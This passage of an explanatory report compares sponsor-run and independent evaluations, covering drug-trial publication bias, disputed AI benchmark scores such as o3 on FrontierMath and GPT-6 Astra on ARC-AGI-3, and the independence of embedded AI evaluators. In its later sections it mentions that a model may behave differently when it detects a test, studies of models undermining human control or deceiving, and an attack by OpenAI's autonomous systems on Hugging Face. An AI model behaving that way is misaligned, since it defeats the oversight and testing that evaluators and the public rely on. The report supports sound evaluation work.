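"Negative" here means that the FDA did not consider the trial clear evidence that the drug worked. The effects are differences from placebo, measured in standard deviations between patients. They cannot be compared directly with Oostrom's 0.17, which uses the spread between trial arms, but the proportions can. Restoring the missing and altered results removes about 24% of the older drugs' published effect, which is close to the quarter that Oostrom's placebo comparisons imply.

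Among the newer antidepressants, vilazodone had the largest gap between its effect size in the FDA's files (0.16) and in journals (0.28). Its maker ran seven trials before approval, and the five negative ones never appeared in a journal. The two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, had almost no gap.

Turner and colleagues also repeated the analysis of the newer group using only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, and the overall inflation fell to about zero. They point out that the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so this analysis leaves out many of the failures that companies had reason to hide.

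Publication bias explains more of Oostrom's estimate than trial design does. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. A result one standard deviation better raised the chance of publication by about 15 percentage points for sponsored arms but only 3 points for other arms, and the 3-point increase could be chance. In the unpublished trials, the sponsorship effect reversed, with drugs doing worse when their maker was involved than when it wasn't, as one would expect if companies shelved the trials they lost.

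Adding the 77 unpublished trials to the published ones reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%, but many more trials are probably missing. Oostrom's data had results for only 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If three trials are missing for every one in the data, and they resemble the known unpublished trials, the effect would fall by about 90%.

Oostrom calls this calculation "back-of-the-envelope", which is fair because each known unpublished trial had to count 19 times to reach the required number. The data support a large role for publication bias in the effect much better than they support the 90% figure.

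### Changed outcomes and generous wording

Readers can miss a negative result even when the trial is published. Two negative trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine were published only in a joint article that pooled their data. The article also changed the planned method of accounting for patients who had dropped out. With the new method, the pooled result was statistically significant, and the article reported it in the abstract. The disappointing results of the separate trials first appeared on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned method, the result was not significant.

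The conclusions can also go further than the data, which is most likely to mislead readers who skip to the last paragraph of an abstract. Cochrane found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83, although only six papers had examined this.

Study 329 combined several of these problems. SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, sponsored this trial of its drug Paxil in 275 depressed young people. The 2001 article implied that the drug was safe and effective for them. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications company wrote every draft with limited input from the named authors, and the article thanked the actual writer for "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham sent the study to doctors who were prescribing Paxil to adolescents. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company for consumer fraud over suppressed and misreported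 trial data.

A 2015 reanalysis concluded that Study 329 had shown neither efficacy nor safety. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that the researchers obtained the original case report forms, which staff fill in for each patient, for 34% of the participants. They found that the original team had put some harmful events in the wrong category, such as recording as "mood lability" what the reanalysts judged to be suicidality.

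Readers could not have discovered that from the published article, however carefully they checked its methods. The damage has lasted, and Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, still cite major reporting problems in influential trials as one reason the evidence on adolescents is hard to interpret.

### Does pre-registration help?

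A public list of trials should make it harder for companies to hide those with unfavorable results. From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Registration doesn't force anyone to publish, but it lets outsiders see that a trial took place and often what its main outcome was supposed to be.

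Oostrom estimates that the sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant drop. Oostrom also found an effect of 0.19 in unregistered trials and almost exactly zero in registered ones. This second comparison is weaker, because only 12% of the sample was registered and the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

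Turner's figures fit this pattern. The share of negative trials that journals reported honestly rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. Neither study can show that registration was the cause. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report many trial results, and around the same time lawsuits and embarrassing studies made it riskier to hide or misreport negative results. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part but accept that much of the improvement might have happened without them.

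Weak enforcement also limits what registration can do. According to Turner and colleagues, the US government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results, and journals claiming to require registration still published many trials that were unregistered or registered late.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials. Like Oostrom, they compared similar trials. They calculated a ratio that falls below 1 when commercially funded trials report larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so they found no clear effect.

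The result changed when the researchers separated company funding from influence over the trial. Studies that looked only at whether a company had provided money gave a ratio of 1.06, which is no sign of exaggeration. Studies that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial gave 0.88, with an interval (0.79 to 0.97) that excludes 1. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but they say it needs confirmation. It suggests that readers should worry more about a funder's control over a trial than about the source of the money.

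Trial reports do not always make the funder's role clear. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, asks authors to describe the funder's part in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. In one of its example statements, the funders had no role in any of these. In another, the funder, Merck Sharp and Dohme, helped to design the study, analyze the data and write the report. Both trials had outside funding, but only the second gave the funder a way to influence the result.

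A larger project by the same Danish group may give a clearer answer. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled data on 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), a modest exaggeration of effects in commercially funded trials. No funding source was reported for 35% of the trials.

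*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) found no substantial difference in response rates associated with industry funding. This is the most awkward negative result for Oostrom, whose antidepressant trials came from the same collection. Part of the explanation is probably that the 2018 analysis included unpublished trials, which Oostrom's main estimate leaves out. It also had little to compare industry-funded trials with, because companies had funded 78% of the 522 trials and many of the others did not disclose any funding.

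Cipriani and colleagues found that a drug looked better when it was the new product in a trial than when it was the older comparison drug, with a ratio of 1.18. Selective reporting around a launch could cause this, but so could doctors' and patients' hopes for a new drug, which would not depend on who funded the trial.

Results from other fields are mixed. In a set of cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no effect (a ratio of 1.01), but companies had funded 88% of the trials, so the comparison group was small. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* found no difference by funder for devices and procedures in trials from 2013 to 2015. But in cancer trials, the odds ratio for a favorable result was 1.89 with for-profit funding and 1.13 with nonprofit funding.

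A single percentage from psychiatric drug trials can't be assumed to hold for every other product. Psychiatric trials measure improvement on scales that a clinician fills in, which leave more room for judgement than laboratory tests do. Many psychiatric trials also fail, so companies have more unfavourable results to hide.

### How AI tests differ from drug trials

The biggest difference between drug trials and AI evaluations is that the FDA receives trial protocols before the trials begin and results afterwards, which let Turner and colleagues count the trials that were never published. AI developers have no comparable duty to register benchmark runs in advance, so outsiders cannot tell what share of its runs a developer published or how much choosing the best ones raised its score.

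A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, so a sponsor's trials may be the only ones a drug ever gets. AI tests can be far cheaper, as the ACLU's was, and outsiders with access to a model can often repeat a developer's test within days, so they may soon catch a misleading score.

Repeating a test is informative only if the two tests match. Oostrom's comparison was possible because Effexor is the same molecule whoever runs the trial. An AI model's score also depends on how the test is set up, so if an outsider measures a lower score than the developer did, bias may not be the reason.

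## How do AI labs' own scores compare with outside measurements?

AI labs' reported scores have been within about three points of an outside measurement on a simple test that outsiders can copy closely. On tests where a model works through many steps, the same model can score 63% in one set-up and almost 100% in another. The large gaps that outsiders have traced seem to come mostly from such differences in set-up, though labs tend to advertise the set-up that gives the higher score.

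### Eight models on a science test

Epoch AI made the most direct comparison using GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. For each of eight developers, Epoch took the best model it had already tested and compared the developer's published score with its own.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Difference | Standard error of Epoch's score |
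|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. Developers reported the other seven scores for their own models.

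Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which is the typical size of that score's random error. For GPT-5 this gives 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55. A difference counts as statistically significant if this ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and all eight ratios were between −1 and 1. Epoch concluded that most reported scores align closely with its own and that systematic overestimation is rare.

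The study is too small to rule out inflation of a few points. To be statistically significant, the gap between the developer's reported score and Epoch's would have had to reach 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Opus 4.1. A test with a standard error of 2.7 points would detect a 3-point inflation only about one time in five.

Averaging the seven differences gives a more sensitive test. Six of the seven reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 3.1, so the data are consistent with both no inflation and an average inflation of 3 points. Without inflation, at least six of the seven scores would fall on the same side of Epoch's by chance about one time in eight.

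The true interval is somewhat wider because the developers' own runs also contain random error. If those runs were as noisy as Epoch's, the upper end would be about 4 points. The study therefore rules out labs inflating their GPQA scores by an average of 5 or 10 points, but not by 2 or 3.

Two or three points can matter when models are close. The reported scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were all within 1.8 points of each other, so a small exaggeration could have changed their order. (It didn't here, since Epoch's scores rank them the same way.)

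GPQA is also about the easiest kind of test to reproduce, because the model reads a question and picks an answer, which leaves little room for differences in the harness. A developer could still raise its score by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer, but Epoch found no evidence of that. Epoch compared one model per developer on one benchmark and warns that the result may not hold for others.

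### Why half of the repeated scores disagree

The audit by Reuel and colleagues covers far more tests, and its result is less reassuring. As many as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party (see the first section). Among the rest, the researchers found 181 cases in which at least two organizations had published the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these (51.9%), the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the measure's range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

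The audit flags gaps by their size, regardless of which party reported the higher number, so its result doesn't mean that labs inflated half of those scores. In some cases, neither score came from the developer. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, for example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may not have tested the same one.

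Some of the gaps may also come from the audit itself. Its software has to recognize that "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" are the same benchmark, and also tell apart different benchmarks with similar names. When the researchers checked 200 benchmark names by hand, the software had identified 77.4% correctly. They acknowledge that confusing two benchmarks could create false disagreements.

Chance explains some of the others, because the 5% threshold ignores random error. If two testers each measure the same model with a standard error of 2.7 points, as in a typical row of Epoch's table, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about one time in five.

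A reader who finds a gap usually can't tell which of these explanations applies. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The developer was also the only source more often for agentic benchmarks (15.1%), which test a model on tasks with many steps, than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Agentic scores depend heavily on the harness, so a second measurement would be most useful for them.

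### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a lab's score concerns FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it on November 8 and reported that leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. The first four versions of the accompanying paper did not mention OpenAI's support.

On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in a livestream that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath. He said OpenAI was "able to get over 25%" internally with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. A new version of the FrontierMath paper from the same day included a note thanking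 OpenAI for its support.

The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not to discuss the problems by email. The post argued that most people expected only Epoch to run the benchmark, with no outside access to the questions and answers.

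Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. In a later statement, Epoch said the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it had not done so systematically.

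Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported the same agreement. Commenters on the post doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept this promise. Some pointed out that even without training on the problems, OpenAI could use them to compare versions of a model during development, which would help it raise its score.

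As a safeguard, Epoch had planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, but this set was not ready when OpenAI announced the 25% score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified the claim, though he personally believed the score was legitimate. At that point only OpenAI had published a score for o3, which makes the 25% a developer-commissioned evaluation.

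OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch published its own result on April 18, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. In Epoch's test, o3 solved about 10% of the problems, 15 points below OpenAI's own score. With test sets of this size, that gap is about four times the typical random error, so chance is a poor explanation.

The two tests used different versions of the model, which OpenAI had changed since December. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimized the released version for speed, cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's test had 180 problems, and Epoch's had 290.

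The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. Epoch's 10% score is about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the 180 problems that OpenAI used, o3 would have scored only 16% on that set in Epoch's test.

A change to the model can't be the whole explanation either, because the smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% for it with a Python tool, and Epoch measured 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. The harness and computing power therefore probably mattered a good deal. Epoch's token limit may have held the models back, since Epoch raised it tenfold in November 2025 after seeing more and more models run out.

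No one has published a test that separates these causes. Epoch's result also can't show whether OpenAI benefited from seeing the problems, because OpenAI had access to most of the ones Epoch used.

OpenAI's 25% was probably a real result for a version of o3 that the public never received. Chen said the score came from aggressive settings, and the company's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's later result. But he compared the high figure with the scores of products already available, which made o3's lead look larger than customers would experience. Anyone deciding whether to use o3 in April 2025 would have done better to rely on Epoch's 10%.

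### FrontierMath since o3

Both figures were less reliable than they appeared, because many of the problems had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version, released that June, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the o3 scores, since both OpenAI and Epoch had used uncorrected versions.

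Scores are now close to the maximum. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the revised benchmark. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so this means 40 correct answers. Later that month, the technology writer henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra had solved the remaining problem.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but that can't explain the high scores in general. At launch, OpenAI's table listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, though OpenAI later changed that figure more than once.

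Epoch has since introduced a benchmark that avoids some of the old arguments. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, by Burnham, describes 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, written in the language of the proof checker Lean. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. No developer can have seen the solutions in advance, and the budget limits how far extra computing power can raise a score.

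### Which ARC-AGI-3 score should a reader believe?

With o3, outsiders could only guess at what OpenAI had done differently. A dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is more informative because the tester ran the same model both ways. The benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

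ARC Prize deliberately keeps its standard harness plain so that every company's model faces the same conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed much of the model's difficulty to the harness.

The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Without the plans behind those moves, Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

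OpenAI repeated the test with two settings that it uses in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it. The second, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

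OpenAI ran this test itself, on games that anyone could study. But in September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games, using both its standard harness and a "provider adapter" with OpenAI's two features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain from the adapter (points) |
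|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. More effort generally raised its score in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, where the score was already close to perfect. The adapter runs also cost 34% to 60% less than the standard runs at the same effort.

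Both results are valid. The 62.7% score measures how Astra performs under the same minimal conditions as its rivals, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The 99.9% score measures how Astra performs with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. A researcher comparing models from several companies needs the first score, while a programmer who plans to build on OpenAI's system with those features on will learn more from the second.

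OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores differ in harness as well as model, and admits that TNW's launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat.

| | Standard harness | OpenAI's two settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No official score |
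| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Scores can be compared fairly only within a column. In the standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points, instead of the 92 in OpenAI's table. The exact lead with OpenAI's settings is unknown because Sol's score on the hidden games with those settings is missing. If the settings helped Sol as much on the hidden games as they did on the public ones, Sol would score between 22% and 33%, and Astra would lead by about 67 to 77 points. Astra is clearly a much better player than Sol, but some of the improvement shown in OpenAI's table came from the settings rather than the new model.

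The same problem affects comparisons with rivals. OpenAI's table lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but according to TNW, Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. This suggests that Opus 5 can score far higher than 30.2%, though not necessarily 100%, because the benchmark also counts actions.

TNW objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9% score, while OpenAI is selling a model. This seems too harsh, because any programmer can switch on the same two features, and OpenAI says the features do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The stronger objection is that the result was placed beside scores from a different harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, clearly labeled.

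### When the outside tester gets it wrong

An independent score can also be too low or too high, partly because the tester does not always get answers from the model it asked for. For example, Claude Fable 5's filters refused some requests and passed others to Claude Opus 4.8. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers could have attributed Opus's answers to Fable.

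The way an evaluator counts refusals can change a score greatly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, ranking second, when Vals AI let Opus answer the questions Fable 5 refused. Counting every refusal as a failure lowered the score to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. On the same benchmark, none of the seven developers' scores in Epoch's study differed from Epoch's own by more than 2.8 points.

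Faulty connections can lower a score too. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the original Tier 4 of FrontierMath, network errors and timeouts interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked such problems as wrong. Grok 4's recorded score was 2%, or one correct answer. If it had solved all eight interrupted problems, which is unlikely, it would have scored 19%.

Epoch handled a similar problem with DeepSeek-V3.2 more carefully. The company hosting the model had a very high error rate, so Epoch picked 100 problems at random and retried them until they finished. This made the score less precise but avoided counting the host's failures against the model.

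Scoring mistakes can last for months. In January 2026, Epoch discovered that its software had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. Fixing the error raised the scores of five versions of OpenAI's models. Epoch publishes these corrections, so its errors are easier to find than those of a tester who keeps no public record.

### How to trace a gap

When two scores disagree, a reader can check the likely causes in this order, starting with those that most change what the test measured.

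1. Check the version of the model. OpenAI's December o3 and its April o3 were different systems, and critics accused Meta of a similar switch with Llama 4.
2. Compare the harnesses, including the tools and whether the model can remember its earlier reasoning. A difference here can outweigh everything below it, as it did for Astra.
3. Look at the effort setting and any limit on tokens or money. A model that ran out of tokens may have been close to an answer.
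4. Find out how many attempts the model had. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of analyzing software without its source code, on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. For Sol, the figures were 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol's attempts had been independent, four would have brought it to about 96%, but models often fail the same task repeatedly.
5. Read the scoring rule, especially how it treats refusals, crashes and partly correct answers.
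6. Make sure that the test sets match. Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% officially, both with the standard harness.

If these all match, the remaining gap may still be random error. The standard error of a difference is √(*a*² + *b*²), where *a* and *b* are the standard errors of the two scores. If both are 2.7 points, the standard error of the difference is 3.8, so the scores would need to differ by about 7.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

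A larger gap between matched tests suggests that one of the testers made a mistake or biased the result, and a third run could help show which one. More often, the published records leave out the settings needed to match the tests. Until someone supplies those settings, it is safer to treat the two scores as results for two different set-ups than to average them or assume that the developer cheated.

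## Who ran the test, who paid, and who could withhold the result?

Two tests with the same settings can deserve different amounts of trust, depending on who chose the settings and who decided whether to publish the score. Reports often call an evaluator "independent", as Clearview's did on its cover, without explaining who held those powers. Pressure from a client can corrupt even a simple measurement. In an experiment in India, factory auditors became far more honest once the factories no longer chose or paid them. AI labs gave outside evaluators much deeper access in late 2026, but the labs still choose the evaluators and can remove evidence from what they publish.

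### When auditors stopped working for the factories

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report the readings to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, moved about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, to a new auditing system for two years. Under this system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers then returned to some factories to repeat the auditors' readings (a back-check). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept the old system,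 and the researchers took their own measurements there for comparison.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

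Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so a switch to better auditors doesn't explain the change.

The experiment introduced random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The 80% figure also can't be applied to AI, because a second engineer can check a dust reading within days, while an AI evaluator makes many choices that have no single right answer. But the same temptation exists wherever a company can replace a tester whose results it dislikes.

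### Researchers with ties to the company

An evaluator's staff can have a stake in the result even when the company did not pay for the test. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017, in the medical journal BMJ) checked whether the lead researchers of 195 drug trials published in 2013 had financial ties to the drug's maker, such as consulting fees, speaking fees or shares.

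| | Favorable result | Unfavorable result | Share favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead researcher had ties | 103 | 29 | 78% |
| No lead researcher had ties | 33 | 30 | 52% |

Results were favorable in 103 of the 132 trials with ties (78%) and 33 of the 63 without (52%), so trials with ties had favorable results about 1.5 times as often. The odds ratio, which compares odds rather than these percentages, was 3.2. It was 3.6 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7) after the researchers adjusted for who had funded the trial.

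This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the ties at random. Companies may prefer to hire consultants who already work on promising drugs, in which case the ties would be correlated with good results without causing them. Still, adjusting for funding did not weaken the association, so a reader who checks only who paid for a study may miss a conflict of interest.

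### Signs of independence in a report

Evaluators seldom describe their independence in one place. The answers tend to be scattered through the biographies, the methods and the footnotes.

The evaluators' biographies show whether they have tested this kind of system before. Eminence in a related subject doesn't replace that experience, because the mistakes that ruin a test are usually in measurement. Clearview's panel included a former chief judge and an AI researcher, but it still left out the searches that could have produced a false match. A review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, illustrates what a specialist can add. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model.

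METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that it had found in earlier research how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A panel of famous scientists might well have trusted the survey because knowledgeable people had filled it in. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

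The next question is who picked the evaluator and what it received in return. Free computing power, early access to models and the prospect of a larger contract can give an evaluator something to lose, just as money can.

The scope of an evaluation can determine its result before testing starts. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it asked METR to review how it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned better testing, related to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days. METR (2025) therefore did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model. A reader who saw only that "METR reviewed the safety testing" could easily assume that METR had considered this too.

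An evaluator's access limits what it can find. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because the company may already have been using the model internally for months. Testing a finished model also reveals little about the company's monitoring, and the model may behave differently if it detects the test. Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says the problem arose much too early in development for a final test to catch it.

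Only the developer can grant inside access, so an evaluator who sees more of the company usually depends more on its goodwill. An outsider who buys the product and tests it has nothing to lose by offending the developer, but cannot look inside.

A careful report also explains what the judges knew when they marked the answers. Clearview's panelists knew whom each search was supposed to find, which may have made a lookalike seem more convincing. Knowing the results can also bias automated tests. When a crash or dropped connection interrupts a run, someone has to decide whether to repeat it, and a tester who can see the scores may repeat only the failed runs that hurt a favored system. For *IB²*, a benchmark of AI systems on office work, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) required people to make these decisions without seeing whether the answers were correct. None of the 18 other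 benchmarks they examined specified such a rule.

Finally, a reader should check whether anyone could edit the report or block its publication. METR wrote its gpt-oss review under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. In a footnote, METR discloses that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, and says that its conclusions did not change. Readers know about the removal only because METR was able to mention it, and a report without such a footnote may have had more removed.

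### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first result of Amodei's pledge, a METR team that began working with such access in October. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

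OpenAI's program started in November with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
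|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine human control | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior |
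| Company's power over the report | No veto, but can require redactions | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Can request redaction of non-public information; bars results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Under one of OpenAI's other two agreements, METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which the model learns from rewards). OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Under the other, Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

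#### Pay

Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. METR took no payment for an assessment of Anthropic it published in November 2026, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Accenture, a consulting firm that will also embed evaluators at Anthropic, has a closer financial relationship with the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A harsh report could therefore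 put a lot of other business at risk. Anthropic says the money should come from a common pool or from government, as it did in Gujarat's new system, but that neither source exists yet.

#### Redaction and delay

Labs have reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic says some of it could help malicious actors and that other details, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

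Redaction can leave readers with little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

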